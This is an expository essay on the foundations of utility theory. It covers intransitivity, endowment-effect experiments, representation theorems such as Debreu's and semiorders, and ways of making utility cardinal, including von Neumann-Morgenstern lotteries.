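In *The Pure Theory of Consumers Behavior*, Georgescu-Roegen (1936) distinguished true indifference surfaces from the surfaces a mathematician gets by joining up slopes. As Oliveira and Portella (2017) explain in *Two faces of the same Georgescu-Roegen*, two bundles can lie on the same mathematical surface without the person being indifferent between them. Inferring that she is indifferent requires assuming that her preferences are transitive. Even with two goods, a shopper who moves along a curve in steps too small for her to notice, like the single grains of sugar in the coffee, can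 reach a bundle that she doesn't rank level with the first.

Georgescu-Roegen doubted that people can compare goods finely enough for transitivity to hold. He thought a person always has some chance of choosing the option she likes less, though the chance falls as she gains experience of the goods. *Probabilising the consumer* credits him with pioneering the definition of probabilistic preference.

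Georgescu-Roegen later compared two ways a shopper might choose. She might be like a bird, which surveys a field from above and dives at the best spot, or like a worm, which picks a direction from where it is and crawls. An indifference map assumes that she is like the bird. Slopes require only that she know what the worm knows, and Georgescu-Roegen thought this might be the more realistic assumption. He also thought that a person's tastes change with what she experiences along the way.

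Paul Samuelson started from purchases instead, because he doubted that people could know their rates of substitution by introspection any better than their utilities. In 1938 he proposed that if a shopper buys one bundle when she could have afforded another, she never buys the other when she could afford the first. He later wrote that this condition was almost enough to derive a utility function but could not settle integrability on its own. It compares only two bundles at a time, so it can miss cycles of three or more. By 1950 economists had a stronger condition that covers chains of any length. For example, if she buys X when she could afford Y, and Y when she could afford Z, she must not buy Z when she could afford X. If her purchases meet this condition, they fit an ordinary utility function.

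Oliveira and Portella quote the historian of economics Wade Hands, who thinks that Samuelson changed the question rather than answering it. Hands seems right. The stronger condition rules out cycles directly, so it describes how a shopper's purchases must look to fit a transitive ranking, but gives no reason to expect people to have one. The mathematical condition on R and S has a similar limitation. If a shopper's rates fail it, no smooth utility function can produce them. But if they pass, Georgescu-Roegen's point still applies, and the shopper's comparisons of distant bundles may be intransitive.

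### Mugs and chocolate bars

According to Hands, the economists who argued about integrability in the 1930s were also arguing about whether people's preferences depend on what they already have. Knetsch (1989) tested this directly in *The Endowment Effect and Evidence of Nonreversible Indifference Curves*.

He gave coffee mugs to 76 students at the University of Victoria, who kept them while they filled in a short questionnaire. An experimenter then showed them a large Swiss chocolate bar and told them they could swap the mug for it. To trade, they only had to hold up a piece of coloured paper, and an experimenter made the exchange immediately. Another 87 students started with the chocolate and could swap it for a mug, while 55 students started with neither and chose between the two.

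| Starting position | Students | Preferred the mug | Preferred the chocolate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mug | 76 | 89% | 11% |
| Chocolate | 87 | 10% | 90% |
| Neither | 55 | 56% | 44% |

Of the students who started with the mug, 89 per cent kept it. If the groups had similar tastes, at most 10 per cent of students would have ended up with the mug whichever item they started with, so at least 79 per cent would have kept whichever item they received.

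Knetsch also tested trades against money at Simon Fraser University. He gave 41 students two smaller chocolate bars each and asked for the lowest price at which they would sell both. Another 39 students received two dollars each and said how many bars they would need in exchange. A random draw set the terms, so each student did best by answering honestly, and Knetsch checked beforehand that most of them understood this. On average, the students who owned the bars valued them at about $1.83 each, and the students who owned the money valued them at about $0.90 each.

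Knetsch concluded that indifference curves are not reversible, and he drew the curves in a later experiment, which Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1991) describe in *Anomalies*. Some people started with five pens and others with $4.50, and he offered everyone a series of trades between pens and dollars. He used the offers they accepted and rejected to infer a curve for each person and an average curve for each group. The two average curves cross. No individual's curves crossed, because each person was in only one group and so had only one curve, but Kahneman and colleagues argue that random assignment makes it reasonable to attribute the crossing to a representative person.

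Whether ownership caused these results is less clear. Plott and Zeiler (2005), in *Asymmetries in Exchange Behavior Incorrectly Interpreted as Evidence of Prospect Theory*, accept that other researchers have replicated Knetsch's mug result many times. But when they changed the procedure, people were no longer reluctant to trade, even though they still owned the item they started with. They suggest, for example, that people may respond to how they received the item, particularly whether the experimenter seemed to choose it for them. If so, Knetsch may have measured the effects of his procedure rather than stable preferences. These experiments don't explain every difference between buying and selling prices, which Plott and Zeiler treat as a separate question.

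### A separate ranking for each endowment

If ownership changes what people prefer, crossing indifference curves may not show that their preferences are intransitive. Kahneman and colleagues say that the usual rule against crossing assumes reversibility, which means that if someone who owns X is indifferent between keeping it and trading it for Y, she will also be indifferent about trading back once she owns Y.

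The proof with A, B and C makes the same assumption, because every step uses a single ranking that doesn't depend on what the shopper owns. *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect* (1990) notes that economists draw indifference curves "without reference to current endowments". If her ranking does depend on her endowment, she might be indifferent between A and B when she starts with plenty of bread, and between A and C when she starts with plenty of milk. Transitivity can't combine ties from different rankings, so step 5 no longer follows and the two curves can cross.

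Kahneman and colleagues explain the reluctance to trade by *loss aversion*, the tendency for losses to matter about twice as much as equal gains. Suppose gaining either a mug or a chocolate bar counts as 5 for a student, and losing either counts as −10. If she owns the mug, keeping it scores 0 and swapping scores 5 − 10 = −5, so she keeps it. If she owns the chocolate, she keeps that for the same reason. If she owns neither, both score 5 and she is indifferent. For each starting point, every option gets a single number, so her ranking from that starting point is transitive.

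A single ranking couldn't describe her anyway, since it would have to put each item above the other. Knetsch's results are therefore better evidence that preferences depend on endowments than that preferences are intransitive. The results might also be evidence of preferential gaps. A student who can't compare the two items has no reason to swap in either direction, and she may refuse a range of prices as both buyer and seller. Knetsch's two experiments don't distinguish preferential gaps from loss aversion.

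Relative preferences still make it harder to judge whether a trade benefits someone. In an experiment by Kahneman and colleagues, students who owned a mug wanted a median of $7.12 to give it up. Students offered either a mug or money chose the money once it reached a median of $3.12. Both groups were choosing whether to go home with a mug or with cash. If someone would take $5 instead of a mug before she owns one but refuse $5 for it afterwards, we need a further reason to say which ranking shows what is better for her. Even if both rankings are transitive, we need a separate utility function for each.

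## When can a ranking be turned into numbers?

A utility function can represent a ranking of finitely many options exactly when the ranking is complete and transitive. With infinitely many options, both properties are still necessary but not always sufficient. Results like these are called *representation theorems*, which show that a certain kind of numerical function can represent any preferences that satisfy certain axioms. Other representation theorems cover agents with preferential gaps or intransitive ties, whom no ordinary utility function can represent.

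### Counting the options

For a finite set of options, we can turn the ranking into numbers by counting. Let u(X) be the number of options that the agent weakly prefers X to, including X itself. Suppose Ana adds risotto to her list of dishes and ranks it level with the pasta. The curry gets 4, because she ranks it at least as high as all four dishes. The pasta and the risotto get 3 each, and the soup gets 1.

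For u to be a utility function, u(X) must be at least as large as u(Y) exactly when the agent weakly prefers X to Y. Suppose the agent weakly prefers X to Y. If it also weakly prefers Y to some option Z, then by transitivity it weakly prefers X to Z. Every option that counts towards Y's number therefore counts towards X's too, so u(X) is at least as large as u(Y).

Now suppose the agent does not weakly prefer X to Y. By completeness it weakly prefers Y to X, so everything that counts towards X's number also counts towards Y's. Y also counts towards its own number, because completeness covers an option paired with itself, but it does not count towards X's. So u(Y) is larger than u(X) by at least one, which completes the proof.

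The count goes wrong if either property fails. The shopper with crossing indifference curves is indifferent between A and B and between A and C, but strictly prefers C to B. A and C get 3 and B gets 2, so A scores higher than B even though she is indifferent between them. Another person can't compare an apple with an orange, even if the apple comes with a penny. The apple with the penny gets 2, while the apple and the orange get 1 each. Someone reading these scores would wrongly conclude that this person is indifferent between the two fruits and prefers the apple with the penny to the orange.

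Real numbers can represent a ranking only if it is transitive and complete, because "greater than or equal to" is transitive and complete on the real numbers. Suppose a function u represents an agent's ranking, and the agent weakly prefers X to Y and Y to Z. Then u(X) ≥ u(Y) and u(Y) ≥ u(Z), so u(X) ≥ u(Z), and the agent must weakly prefer X to Z. Of any two numbers, at least one is greater than or equal to the other, so the agent can have no preferential gaps.

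### Infinitely many options

With infinitely many options, the counts can be infinite. This is easy to fix if the set of options is *countable*, meaning that we can arrange them in a numbered list, even an endless one. We give the first option a weight of 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on, and add up weights instead of counting. The total is never more than 1, and the rest of the proof is the same. Complete and transitive preferences over a countable set therefore always have a utility function.

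But if a shopper can buy any quantity of bread and milk, no list contains all the possible bundles. In 1954 the economist Gérard Debreu proved a theorem that covers this case. *Characterization of the existence of semicontinuous Richter-Peleg multi-utility representations* (2020) gives the general statement that every complete, transitive and continuous ranking has a continuous utility function if the options form a "second countable" space. Bundles of finitely many goods always meet this condition.

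A ranking is *continuous* if small enough changes to the options never overturn a strict preference. If a shopper with a continuous ranking strictly prefers bundle X to bundle Y, she also strictly prefers every bundle close enough to X over every bundle close enough to Y.

It is easiest to see why continuity helps when the shopper always prefers more of both goods. We can compare a bundle of nine loaves and four litres with bundles that contain equal numbers of loaves and litres. She prefers it to one of each but prefers ten of each to it, so her preference must switch somewhere between one and ten. If she strictly preferred either bundle at the switching point, then by continuity she would have the same preference at slightly smaller and slightly larger amounts, and the switch would have to be somewhere else. So she is indifferent at that point, and the number of loaves in the equal bundle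 can serve as the original bundle's utility. If xy represents her ranking, she switches at six of each, because 9 × 4 = 6 × 6.

Continuity is sufficient but not necessary for a ranking to have a utility function. Suppose a shopper needs one whole loaf for her guests and values having it as much as ten litres of milk. If she has y litres of milk, her utility is y + 10 with at least one loaf and y with less. Her ranking jumps at one loaf, so it is not continuous, even though this function represents it.

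Debreu's theory also implies that a complete and transitive ranking has a utility function if and only if some countable set of options separates all the strict preferences. A set separates them if, whenever the agent strictly prefers X to Y, it contains an option Z such that the agent weakly prefers X to Z and Z to Y. *Existence of Richter-Peleg Representation for General Preferences* (Gorno and Monteiro, 2025) extends this condition to incomplete rankings.

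### Bread first, then milk

Suppose a shopper always prefers the bundle with more bread, however much milk the other one has, and uses milk only to break ties. These preferences are called *lexicographic* because a dictionary orders words the same way, by the first letter and then by the second.

Her ranking is complete, because any two different bundles differ in bread or milk. It is also transitive. If she weakly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then X has at least as much bread as Z. If X and Z have equal amounts of bread, Y must have that amount too, so she ranked both pairs by milk, and X has at least as much milk as Z.

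Even so, she has no utility function. Gorno and Monteiro give the classic proof, which supposes that she has one, u, and derives a contradiction. For any quantity of bread t between zero and one loaf, she strictly prefers t with a litre of milk to t without milk, so there is an interval of numbers between u(t, 0) and the larger u(t, 1). If s is a larger quantity of bread, she strictly prefers s without milk to t with a litre, so u(s, 0) is larger than u(t, 1), and the interval for s lies entirely above the interval for t. Each quantity of bread therefore has its own interval, and no two intervals overlap.

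Each interval contains a rational number, meaning a fraction of two whole numbers, because there is one between any two different real numbers. The intervals don't overlap, so choosing one fraction from each gives every quantity of bread a different fraction. But the fractions are countable. One can list the positive ones by the sum of their two parts, starting with 1/1, 1/2, 2/1, 1/3 and 3/1, and put each negative fraction next to its positive counterpart. The quantities of bread between zero and one are not countable. Given any list of infinite decimals, one can write down a decimal that differs from the first entry in its first place, from the second in its second place, and so on, so it isn't on the list. There are therefore too few fractions for all the quantities of bread, and the utility function can't exist.

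Debreu's theorem doesn't apply to her because her ranking is not continuous. She prefers 1.1 loaves without milk to one loaf with a litre of milk, and she would still prefer 1.01 loaves, or 1.001. But these bundles get ever closer to one loaf without milk, which she ranks below one loaf with a litre.

The difficulty disappears if the baker sells only whole loaves. Then x + y/(1 + y) is a utility function for the shopper, because the milk term is always less than 1 and can never make up for a missing loaf. If bread is divisible, we can instead represent each option by a list of numbers. Chipman (1960) showed in *The Foundations of Utility* that such lists, compared in dictionary order, can represent a transitive ordering of any set of alternatives. For this shopper, the list is her loaves followed by her litres of milk.

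### What to do about gaps

Lists of numbers in dictionary order still can't represent preferential gaps, because any two lists are comparable. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a theory of choice under risk that allows for gaps. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021) explain in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* that he wanted a single function that gives X a higher number than Y whenever the agent strictly prefers X to Y, though a higher number need not mean that the agent prefers X.

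Suppose someone can't compare an apple with an orange because the apple is more convenient and the orange tastes better. One function below gives a lot of weight to convenience and another to taste.

| Option | Convenience counts for more | Taste counts for more | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Apple and a penny | 3.01 | 1.01 | 2.01 |
| Orange | 1 | 3 | 2 |

The average is a one-way function. It gives the apple with the penny a higher number than the apple alone, which matches her only strict preference. But it gives the apple and the orange the same number, as if she were indifferent between them, so nobody could recover the gap from the average alone.

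A one-way function still helps her choose, because there is nothing on the menu she strictly prefers to an option with the highest number. But it may rule out other reasonable choices. Offered the orange or the apple with the penny, she could reasonably take either, but the average gives the apple with the penny a higher number. Gorno and Monteiro show that no single function avoids this on every menu. To allow both choices here, it would have to give the orange the same number as the apple with the penny. To allow both choices between the orange and the plain apple, it would have to give those two the same number as well. The apple would then have the same number with or without the penny, although she strictly prefers to have the penny.

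However, Gorno and Monteiro prove that for any one menu, some one-way function gives its highest number to exactly the reasonable choices, provided the ranking is transitive and has a one-way function. Aumann had made a related claim that every reasonable choice from certain menus of lotteries maximises the expected value of some one-way function. In a correction with the same title, Aumann (1964) reported that his theorem was false as stated and showed that stronger assumptions would repair it.

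If we keep both of the original functions, we lose nothing. A *multi-utility representation* is a family of functions such that the agent weakly prefers X to Y exactly when every function in the family gives X at least as high a number as Y. If at least one function also gives X a strictly higher number, the preference is strict. If some functions give X the higher number and others give Y the higher number, there is a gap. In the table, both functions give the apple with the penny a higher number than the apple alone, but only one gives it a higher number than the orange, and the other gives it a lower number.

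Every transitive ranking has such a family, as long as the agent ranks each option level with itself. *Partial representations of orderings* (2024) credits this result to the economists Özgür Evren and Efe Ok. To prove it, define a function for each option Z that gives X the number 1 if the agent weakly prefers X to Z and 0 if not. If the agent weakly prefers X to Y, transitivity ensures that X gets a 1 wherever Y does. Conversely, suppose every function gives X at least as high a number as Y. The function for Y gives Y a 1, so it must also give X a 1, which means that the agent weakly prefers X to Y. The proof works without completeness and for any number of options, so even the bread-first shopper has a multi-utility representation.

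This construction can need as many functions as there are options, and each function contains very little information. In 2004, Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Ok found a more useful family of functions for lotteries. As McCarthy and colleagues describe the result, it needs a strong form of continuity and the assumption that mixing the same third lottery into two others doesn't change how the agent ranks them. The agent then weakly prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has at least as high an expected utility on every function in the family. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok asked whether weaker forms of continuity would be enough. McCarthy and colleagues show that the weakest candidate is not enough if there are infinitely many possible outcomes.

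*Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) interprets the family as a group of complete rankings that must be unanimous. This interpretation is natural for a committee, or for a person torn between convenience and taste. But the functions need not correspond to distinct points of view, so counting them doesn't show how many the person has. Adding the average of the two functions in the table to the family would leave her preferences unchanged, because whenever both functions favour an option, their average does too.

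A family of functions cannot represent intransitive preferences either. If every function gives X at least as high a number as Y, and Y at least as high a number as Z, then every function gives X at least as high a number as Z.

### Differences too small to notice

The drinker with the thousand cups of coffee therefore needs a different kind of representation. Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, proposed one for people who can't perceive small differences in utility. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) gives a simple version, with a utility function u and a fixed threshold δ above zero. The agent strictly prefers X to Y exactly when

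u(X) > u(Y) + δ.

Suppose the drinker can taste a difference only when it is more than 50 grains of sugar. Let each cup's utility be minus its number of grains, and let δ be 50. She is indifferent between cups with 0 and 40 grains, and between cups with 40 and 80, but she strictly prefers 0 to 80, so her indifference is intransitive. Her strict preferences are still transitive, because two steps of more than 50 grains in the same direction always add up to more than 50.

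Rankings of this kind are called *semiorders*, and they meet two conditions. First, if she strictly prefers A to B and B to C, then for any fourth cup D, she must strictly prefer A to D or D to C. This is because A has over 100 grains less sugar than C, so D can't be within 50 grains of both. Second, if she strictly prefers A to B and C to D, she must strictly prefer A to D or C to B, because whichever of A and C has less sugar has over 50 grains less than both B and D. The logicians Dana Scott and Patrick Suppes proved that, for finitely many options, any strict preferences that meet these conditions have a threshold representation.

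The person with the fruit fails the first of these conditions. She strictly prefers an apple with two pennies to an apple with one, and that to an apple alone, but has no strict preference between any of them and the orange. A threshold can therefore represent a lack of preference when the difference is too small to notice, but not when the options are too different to compare.

The tutorial describes u as cardinal because the size of a difference now matters. But u isn't cardinal in the sense that requires ratios of differences to be meaningful. We could change the three cups' values from 0, −40 and −80 to 0, −30 and −70, and the drinker's preferences would be the same even though the two steps would no longer be equal. We couldn't cube the original numbers, however, because all the differences would then exceed the threshold of 50. The threshold therefore makes the numbers more informative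 than ordinal utilities.

A threshold of 50 grains is also unrealistic if the same 50 grains are harder to taste in a sweeter cup. *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market* explains that Weber's law suggests the smallest noticeable change is proportional to the amount already there. If the drinker notices increases of more than 10 per cent, we can use minus the logarithm of the number of grains as her utility. Going from 100 grains to 110 then changes her utility by the same amount as going from 1,000 to 1,100, so a constant utility threshold works again.

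How much a single ordinary number can represent depends on whether the drinker is indifferent between cups she can't tell apart. If she is, even a one-way function in Gorno and Monteiro's sense is impossible, because their definition requires equal numbers for ties. The cups with 0, 40 and 80 grains would all need the same number, although she strictly prefers the first to the last. But *The Parametric Closure Problem* (2015) treats items within the margin of error as incomparable. If the cups she can't tell apart are also incomparable rather than tied, minus the number of grains is a one-way function.

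### Axioms are not reasons

In an early survey of utility theory, the decision theorist Peter Fishburn gives transitivity as an example of an assumption and the existence of utility numbers as an example of a theorem. The theorem can't justify the assumption, because it shows only that someone with intransitive preferences has no utility function, and doesn't give her a reason to want one.

The bread-first shopper has no utility function, but she can compare any two bundles, and if she has £12 and bread costs £1 a loaf, she buys twelve loaves. The proof that she has no utility function relies on there being more real numbers than fractions, which is no reason to call her irrational. Someone who thinks it foolish to give up a litre of milk for a crumb of bread is criticising what she cares about. The same criticism applies to someone with the utility function 1,000,000x + y, where x is the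 amount of bread and y the amount of milk, who would make almost the same choices.

Having a utility function is not much of an achievement either. A diner who ranks dishes alphabetically has one.

Some of the people who built the theory doubted its completeness axiom. McCarthy and colleagues point out that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, whose theorem about lotteries assumes completeness, thought it "very dubious" that this was an appropriate idealisation. Lederman (2023) quotes Aumann calling completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of all the axioms. Aumann thought the other axioms also described real people inaccurately, but completeness was the one he found hard to accept even as a standard for how people should choose.

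## What must be added to a ranking to make utility cardinal?

An economist who knows only that Ana ranks curry above pasta and pasta above soup can't give the dishes cardinal utilities. The economist could if they also knew how Ana ranks the differences between options, how she ranks bundles whose parts contribute separately to their value, or how she ranks lotteries. Each of these is another ranking, of more complicated things, and it must be complete and transitive too.

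### Ranking differences

Ana's ranking of the three dishes already settles some comparisons between differences. In every utility function that represents her ranking, going from soup to curry is a bigger improvement than going from soup to pasta, because it includes that improvement and adds the one from pasta to curry. But these functions differ on whether the step from soup to pasta is bigger than the step from pasta to curry.

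Baccelli (2023), in *Ordinal utility differences*, works out which of these comparisons a ranking can settle. Suppose someone strictly ranks four options, a, b, c and d, and we compare the difference between a and b with the difference between c and d. In two thirds of the possible rankings, the order alone gives the answer. It fails only when the two differences lie end to end or partly overlap. Baccelli also proves that the comparisons the order settles obey all the usual axioms for ranking differences except completeness. So an ordinal ranking mainly lacks a way to compare the remaining differences.

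With only three dishes, comparing every pair of steps isn't enough to fix the utilities. If Ana says the step from pasta to curry is bigger than the step from soup to pasta, then utilities of 1 for soup, 2 for pasta and 4 for curry fit her answer, but so do 1, 2 and 100. We need more dishes to narrow this down. Suppose Ana finds a stew exactly halfway between soup and curry, so that the step from soup to stew is as big as the step from stew to curry. If soup is 0 and curry is 1, the stew must be 0.5. Dishes halfway between those get 0.25 and 0.75, and by continuing to halve the steps we can place the pasta as precisely as we like.

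This works only if Ana compares the steps consistently. For example, if soup to pasta is at least as big a step as water to tea, and pasta to curry is at least as big as tea to coffee, then soup to curry must be at least as big as water to coffee. Samuelson wrote in 1938 that there was no reason anyone's preferences should obey "this arbitrary restriction". Baccelli's result weakens the complaint, since even an ordinal ranking satisfies the condition wherever it determines the comparisons. But someone could still compare the remaining differences inconsistently.

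The idea of ranking differences came from Pareto, the founder of ordinalism. He suggested that a person might know whether she gains more satisfaction by moving from one basket of goods to a second than by moving from a third to a fourth. *Choice-based cardinal utility* (Baccelli and Mongin, 2016) explains that he then set such comparisons aside as too imprecise for science. In 1934 the economist Oskar Lange took up Pareto's remark and claimed that anyone who could make these comparisons had a cardinal utility function. His proof was unsound, and the mathematician Franz Alt supplied proper axioms in 1936.

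*How Cardinal Utility Entered Economic Analysis during the Ordinal Revolution* (Moscati, 2013) shows that the modern notion of cardinal utility came out of this discussion, which was liveliest between 1934 and 1938, while economists were still building the ordinal theory. Samuelson did much to define and popularise cardinal utility.

Allen objected in 1935 that no act of choice could express a comparison of differences. Ana can show that she prefers curry to pasta by ordering the curry, but it's hard to see what she could order to show that her preference for curry over pasta is stronger than her preference for pasta over soup. Allen thought economists would have to rely on introspection or on asking people.

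Twenty years later, the philosopher Patrick Suppes and his co-author Muriel Winet proposed a choice that might reveal which of two preferences is stronger. A housewife owns a toaster and a floor waxer, and she can trade either the toaster for a waffle iron or the waxer for a blender. If she trades the toaster, her preference for the waffle iron over the toaster is stronger than her preference for the blender over the waxer. Baccelli and Mongin think this is the most promising way to base cardinal utility on choice. They point out that ordinalism combines three claims: utility only represents preferences, preferences only put options in order, and choices reveal only that order. Suppes could accept the first claim and reject the other two, so his cardinal utility didn't have to be an amount of pleasure.

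However, the housewife is really choosing between two pairs of appliances, the waffle iron with the waxer or the toaster with the blender. Her choice shows which improvement is bigger only if the value of each appliance doesn't depend on what else she owns. This condition fails if, for example, she wants a blender mainly to mix waffle batter. Suppes never tested the method, and in 1965 he and Luce wrote that they knew of no experiment that had tried it.

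### Adding up separate parts

A ranking of bundles is *additively separable* if some utility function for it is a sum with one term for each good:

u(x, y, z) = f(x) + g(y) + h(z).

In 1960 Debreu found the condition for such a sum to exist. Suppose a person's ranking of bundles is complete, transitive and continuous, and at least three goods matter to her. Her ranking is additively separable, meaning that such a sum represents it, exactly when the following holds for every pair of bundles: if both contain the same amounts of some goods, those amounts don't affect how she ranks the two. Someone who prefers milk to orange juice when she has cereal, and orange juice to milk when she doesn't, fails this condition.

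If the condition holds, we can use one good to measure the utility of another. The shopper whose ranking of bread and milk is represented by xy is indifferent between three loaves with six litres and six loaves with three litres, so going from three loaves to six makes up for losing three of her six litres. She is also indifferent between six loaves with six litres and twelve loaves with three, so going from six loaves to twelve makes up for the same loss of milk. If her utility is a sum of one term for bread and one for milk, the two steps in bread must therefore add the same amount of utility. Of the four utility functions that earlier represented her ranking, only ln x + ln y is a sum of this kind, and in it both steps are ln 2, or about 0.69. We can still choose only the unit and the zeros.

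With only two goods, Debreu's condition is too weak, because anyone who always wants more of both meets it. We also have to check that steps in bread that are equal when measured by one change in milk are equal when measured by any other. The shopper passes this test. For instance, going from ten litres of milk to five also offsets going from three loaves to six or from six to twelve.

This method needs only ordinary choices between bundles, but it doesn't show that the shopper feels the same improvement at each step. We could also represent her ranking by the product xy, and then the steps from three loaves to six and from six to twelve would have equal utility ratios instead of equal utility differences. Baccelli and Mongin call utilities like these "relatively cardinal" because they are unique up to the choice of zero and unit only after we have chosen the form of the representation. The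 same is true of utilities that come from a ranking of differences. Replacing 0, 1 and 2 by 1, 2 and 4 keeps all the information if we compare ratios instead of differences.

The parts that we add up can also be periods of time. Samuelson used this idea in 1937 in an attempt to find what he called a "unique" measure of utility, which economists would now call a cardinal one. Fievet (2021), in *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility*, reconstructs his method. A person receives a sum of money, spends it over a fixed period, and earns interest on whatever she hasn't yet spent. Samuelson assumed that she maximises

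J = ∫ U(x) e^(−πt) dt,

where x is her rate of spending at time t, U(x) is its utility, and π is the rate at which she discounts future utility. She does best when she can't gain by moving a pound from one date to another, which means that

U′(x) = λ e^((π − r)t),

where r is the interest rate and λ is a constant that sets the unit of utility.

Her spending then reveals the shape of U. Suppose the interest rate is 5 per cent and she discounts future utility at 2 per cent, so the marginal utility of her spending falls by 3 per cent a year. If her spending grows by 3 per cent a year, marginal utility halves whenever spending doubles, and U must be a logarithm. If her spending grows by 6 per cent a year, marginal utility halves only when spending quadruples, and U must be a square root. Samuelson suggested finding her discount rate by looking for the interest rate at which her spending stays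 constant.

The method depends on her choosing whole spending plans. If she only ranked single payments at different dates, we could square U and double π without changing her ranking.

Samuelson said it was "completely arbitrary" to assume that people maximise a sum like this. The assumption requires a person's satisfaction at each moment to depend only on what she consumes then. Fievet gives the counterexample of a diner who values her first course differently depending on whether there will be a second. She argues that Samuelson never found cardinal utility very plausible, because people in his experiment must make comparisons of utility that ordinary shopping doesn't require.

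### Ranking lotteries

The best-known way to make utility cardinal uses risk. Von Neumann and Morgenstern published their theory in 1944, and textbooks now usually state it with four axioms about how an agent ranks lotteries. An outcome that is certain also counts as a lottery.

| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Completeness | For any two lotteries, the agent weakly prefers at least one to the other |
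| Transitivity | If it weakly prefers L to M and M to N, it weakly prefers L to N |
| Continuity | If it strictly prefers L to M and M to N, it ranks M level with some mixture of L and N |
| Independence | It weakly prefers L to M exactly when it weakly prefers a mixture of L and N to a mixture of M and N with the same probabilities |

Suppose Ana prefers curry to pasta, and the waiter will toss a coin after she orders. If it lands heads, she gets her order, and if it lands tails, she gets soup instead. Independence requires her to order the curry, because her order makes no difference if the coin lands tails.

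According to the theorem, an agent satisfies all four axioms if and only if some utility function assigns higher expected utility to whichever of any two lotteries the agent strictly prefers, and equal expected utility to both when the agent is indifferent between them. The theory takes probabilities as given, so, as Fishburn notes, it does not address how people form their own probabilities.

To find Ana's utilities, the waiter sets curry, her best outcome, at 1 and soup, her worst, at 0. He then offers her either pasta for certain or a lottery that gives curry with probability p and soup otherwise. She takes the lottery when p is 0.9 and the pasta when p is 0.3. He adjusts p and finds that she is indifferent at 0.6, so he gives pasta a utility of 0.6.

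Transitivity and independence ensure that this number is unique. Suppose one lottery gives a 0.7 chance of curry and another gives a 0.6 chance, with soup otherwise. They differ only in a 0.1 chance that goes to curry in the first lottery and soup in the second. Ana prefers curry to soup, so by independence she prefers the first lottery. If she ranked the pasta level with both lotteries, then by transitivity she would have to rank the lotteries level with each other, which would contradict that preference.

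We can now use the number to evaluate more complicated lotteries. Suppose the waiter offers a 0.2 chance of curry, a 0.5 chance of pasta and a 0.3 chance of soup. Ana ranks pasta level with a 0.6 chance of curry, so by independence we can substitute one for the other without making the lottery better or worse. The 0.5 chance of pasta becomes a 0.3 chance of curry and a 0.2 chance of soup. The whole lottery is therefore level with a 0.5 chance of curry, and 0.5 is also its expected utility:

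0.2 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.5.

With more dishes, we make one substitution at a time, and transitivity links the first lottery in the chain to the last.

Ana is therefore indifferent between any lottery and a simple one between curry and soup, in which the chance of curry equals the original lottery's expected utility. She prefers the simple lottery with the higher chance of curry. By transitivity, she also prefers the original lottery with the higher expected utility, which completes the proof. If her preferences weren't transitive, we couldn't infer her preference between the original lotteries from her preference between the simple ones.

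The waiter's method also requires Ana's preferences to be complete. If she had a preferential gap between the pasta and every lottery with p between 0.5 and 0.7, no single number would be her utility for pasta.

Squaring Ana's utilities leaves the dishes in the same order but reverses her choice between the pasta and an even chance of curry or soup.

| Utilities | Curry | Pasta | Soup | Even chance of curry or soup | Better option |
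|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.5 | Pasta for certain |
| Squared | 1 | 0.36 | 0 | 0.5 | Even chance |

The second row describes someone who would give up the pasta for any chance of curry above 0.36. Once we know how Ana ranks lotteries, we can change only the zero and the unit of her utility scale.

Independence is an extra assumption, and people can violate it without having intransitive preferences. In an example from the French economist Maurice Allais, many people prefer $1 million for certain to a lottery with a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, an 89 per cent chance of $1 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10 per cent chance of $5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. Replacing an 89 per cent chance of $1 million with nothing in both of the first two options gives the second pair, so holding both preferences violates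 independence. The preferences can still be transitive, because a single ranking of all four lotteries can fit both choices. Someone with such a ranking could have an ordinal utility function for lotteries without maximising expected utility.

Independence is like Debreu's condition for goods, with heads and tails in place of bread and milk. It requires that Ana's ranking of the dishes she might get on heads not depend on what she would get on tails.

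Measuring utilities this way is hard. When Suppes, the philosopher Donald Davidson and the psychologist Sidney Siegel tried it in the 1950s, they needed an event that people would treat as exactly as likely as not. Baccelli and Mongin report that people had preferences between heads and tails, and between odd and even numbers on a die. The experimenters therefore used a die with the nonsense syllables ZEJ and ZOJ on its faces, and bets of a few cents. Even then, as Suppes later recognised, the data didn't show clearly whether people maximise expected utility.

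### What do the numbers measure?

After the war, some economists thought that von Neumann and Morgenstern had revived the idea from Jevons's time that satisfaction can be measured. In 1954 Daniel Ellsberg argued that von Neumann and Morgenstern meant something different by "utility". The older writers wanted to compare satisfactions, while von Neumann and Morgenstern derived their numbers from choices between gambles. A person could compare satisfactions consistently and choose between gambles consistently, and the two methods could still produce different scales.

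Suppose, for example, that the satisfaction Ana gets from pasta is halfway between what she gets from soup and from curry. She is cautious and won't give up pasta for a gamble between soup and curry unless the chance of curry is more than 0.6. The pasta is then 0.5 on her scale of satisfaction and 0.6 on her scale for lotteries. Another diner might get a satisfaction of 0.6 from pasta and not be cautious. Ana and this diner would make the same choices between lotteries.

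It is tempting to get strength of preference out of the numbers by algebra. Ana prefers the pasta to an even chance of curry or soup, so

u(pasta) > ½u(curry) + ½u(soup).

Rearranging gives

u(pasta) − u(soup) > u(curry) − u(pasta),

which looks as if she prefers pasta to soup more strongly than curry to pasta. Baccelli and Mongin reject this reading, following an argument by Luce and Howard Raiffa. The four axioms are about how a person ranks lotteries, so any meaning in the utility differences has to come from her attitude to risk. Connecting them with strength of preference would take a further axiom.

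The best argument for making the connection is that caution needs an explanation. If someone turns down an even bet of £100, we can explain it by saying that losing £100 would matter more to her than winning £100. But if the pasta is halfway between the other dishes, the coin toss offers Ana as much to gain as to lose, and it's unclear what she is being cautious about. Perhaps she hates waiting to find out, but then we should count the waiting as part of the outcome. However, she might just care more about avoiding the worst result, and nothing in the idea of satisfaction shows that this would be a mistake.

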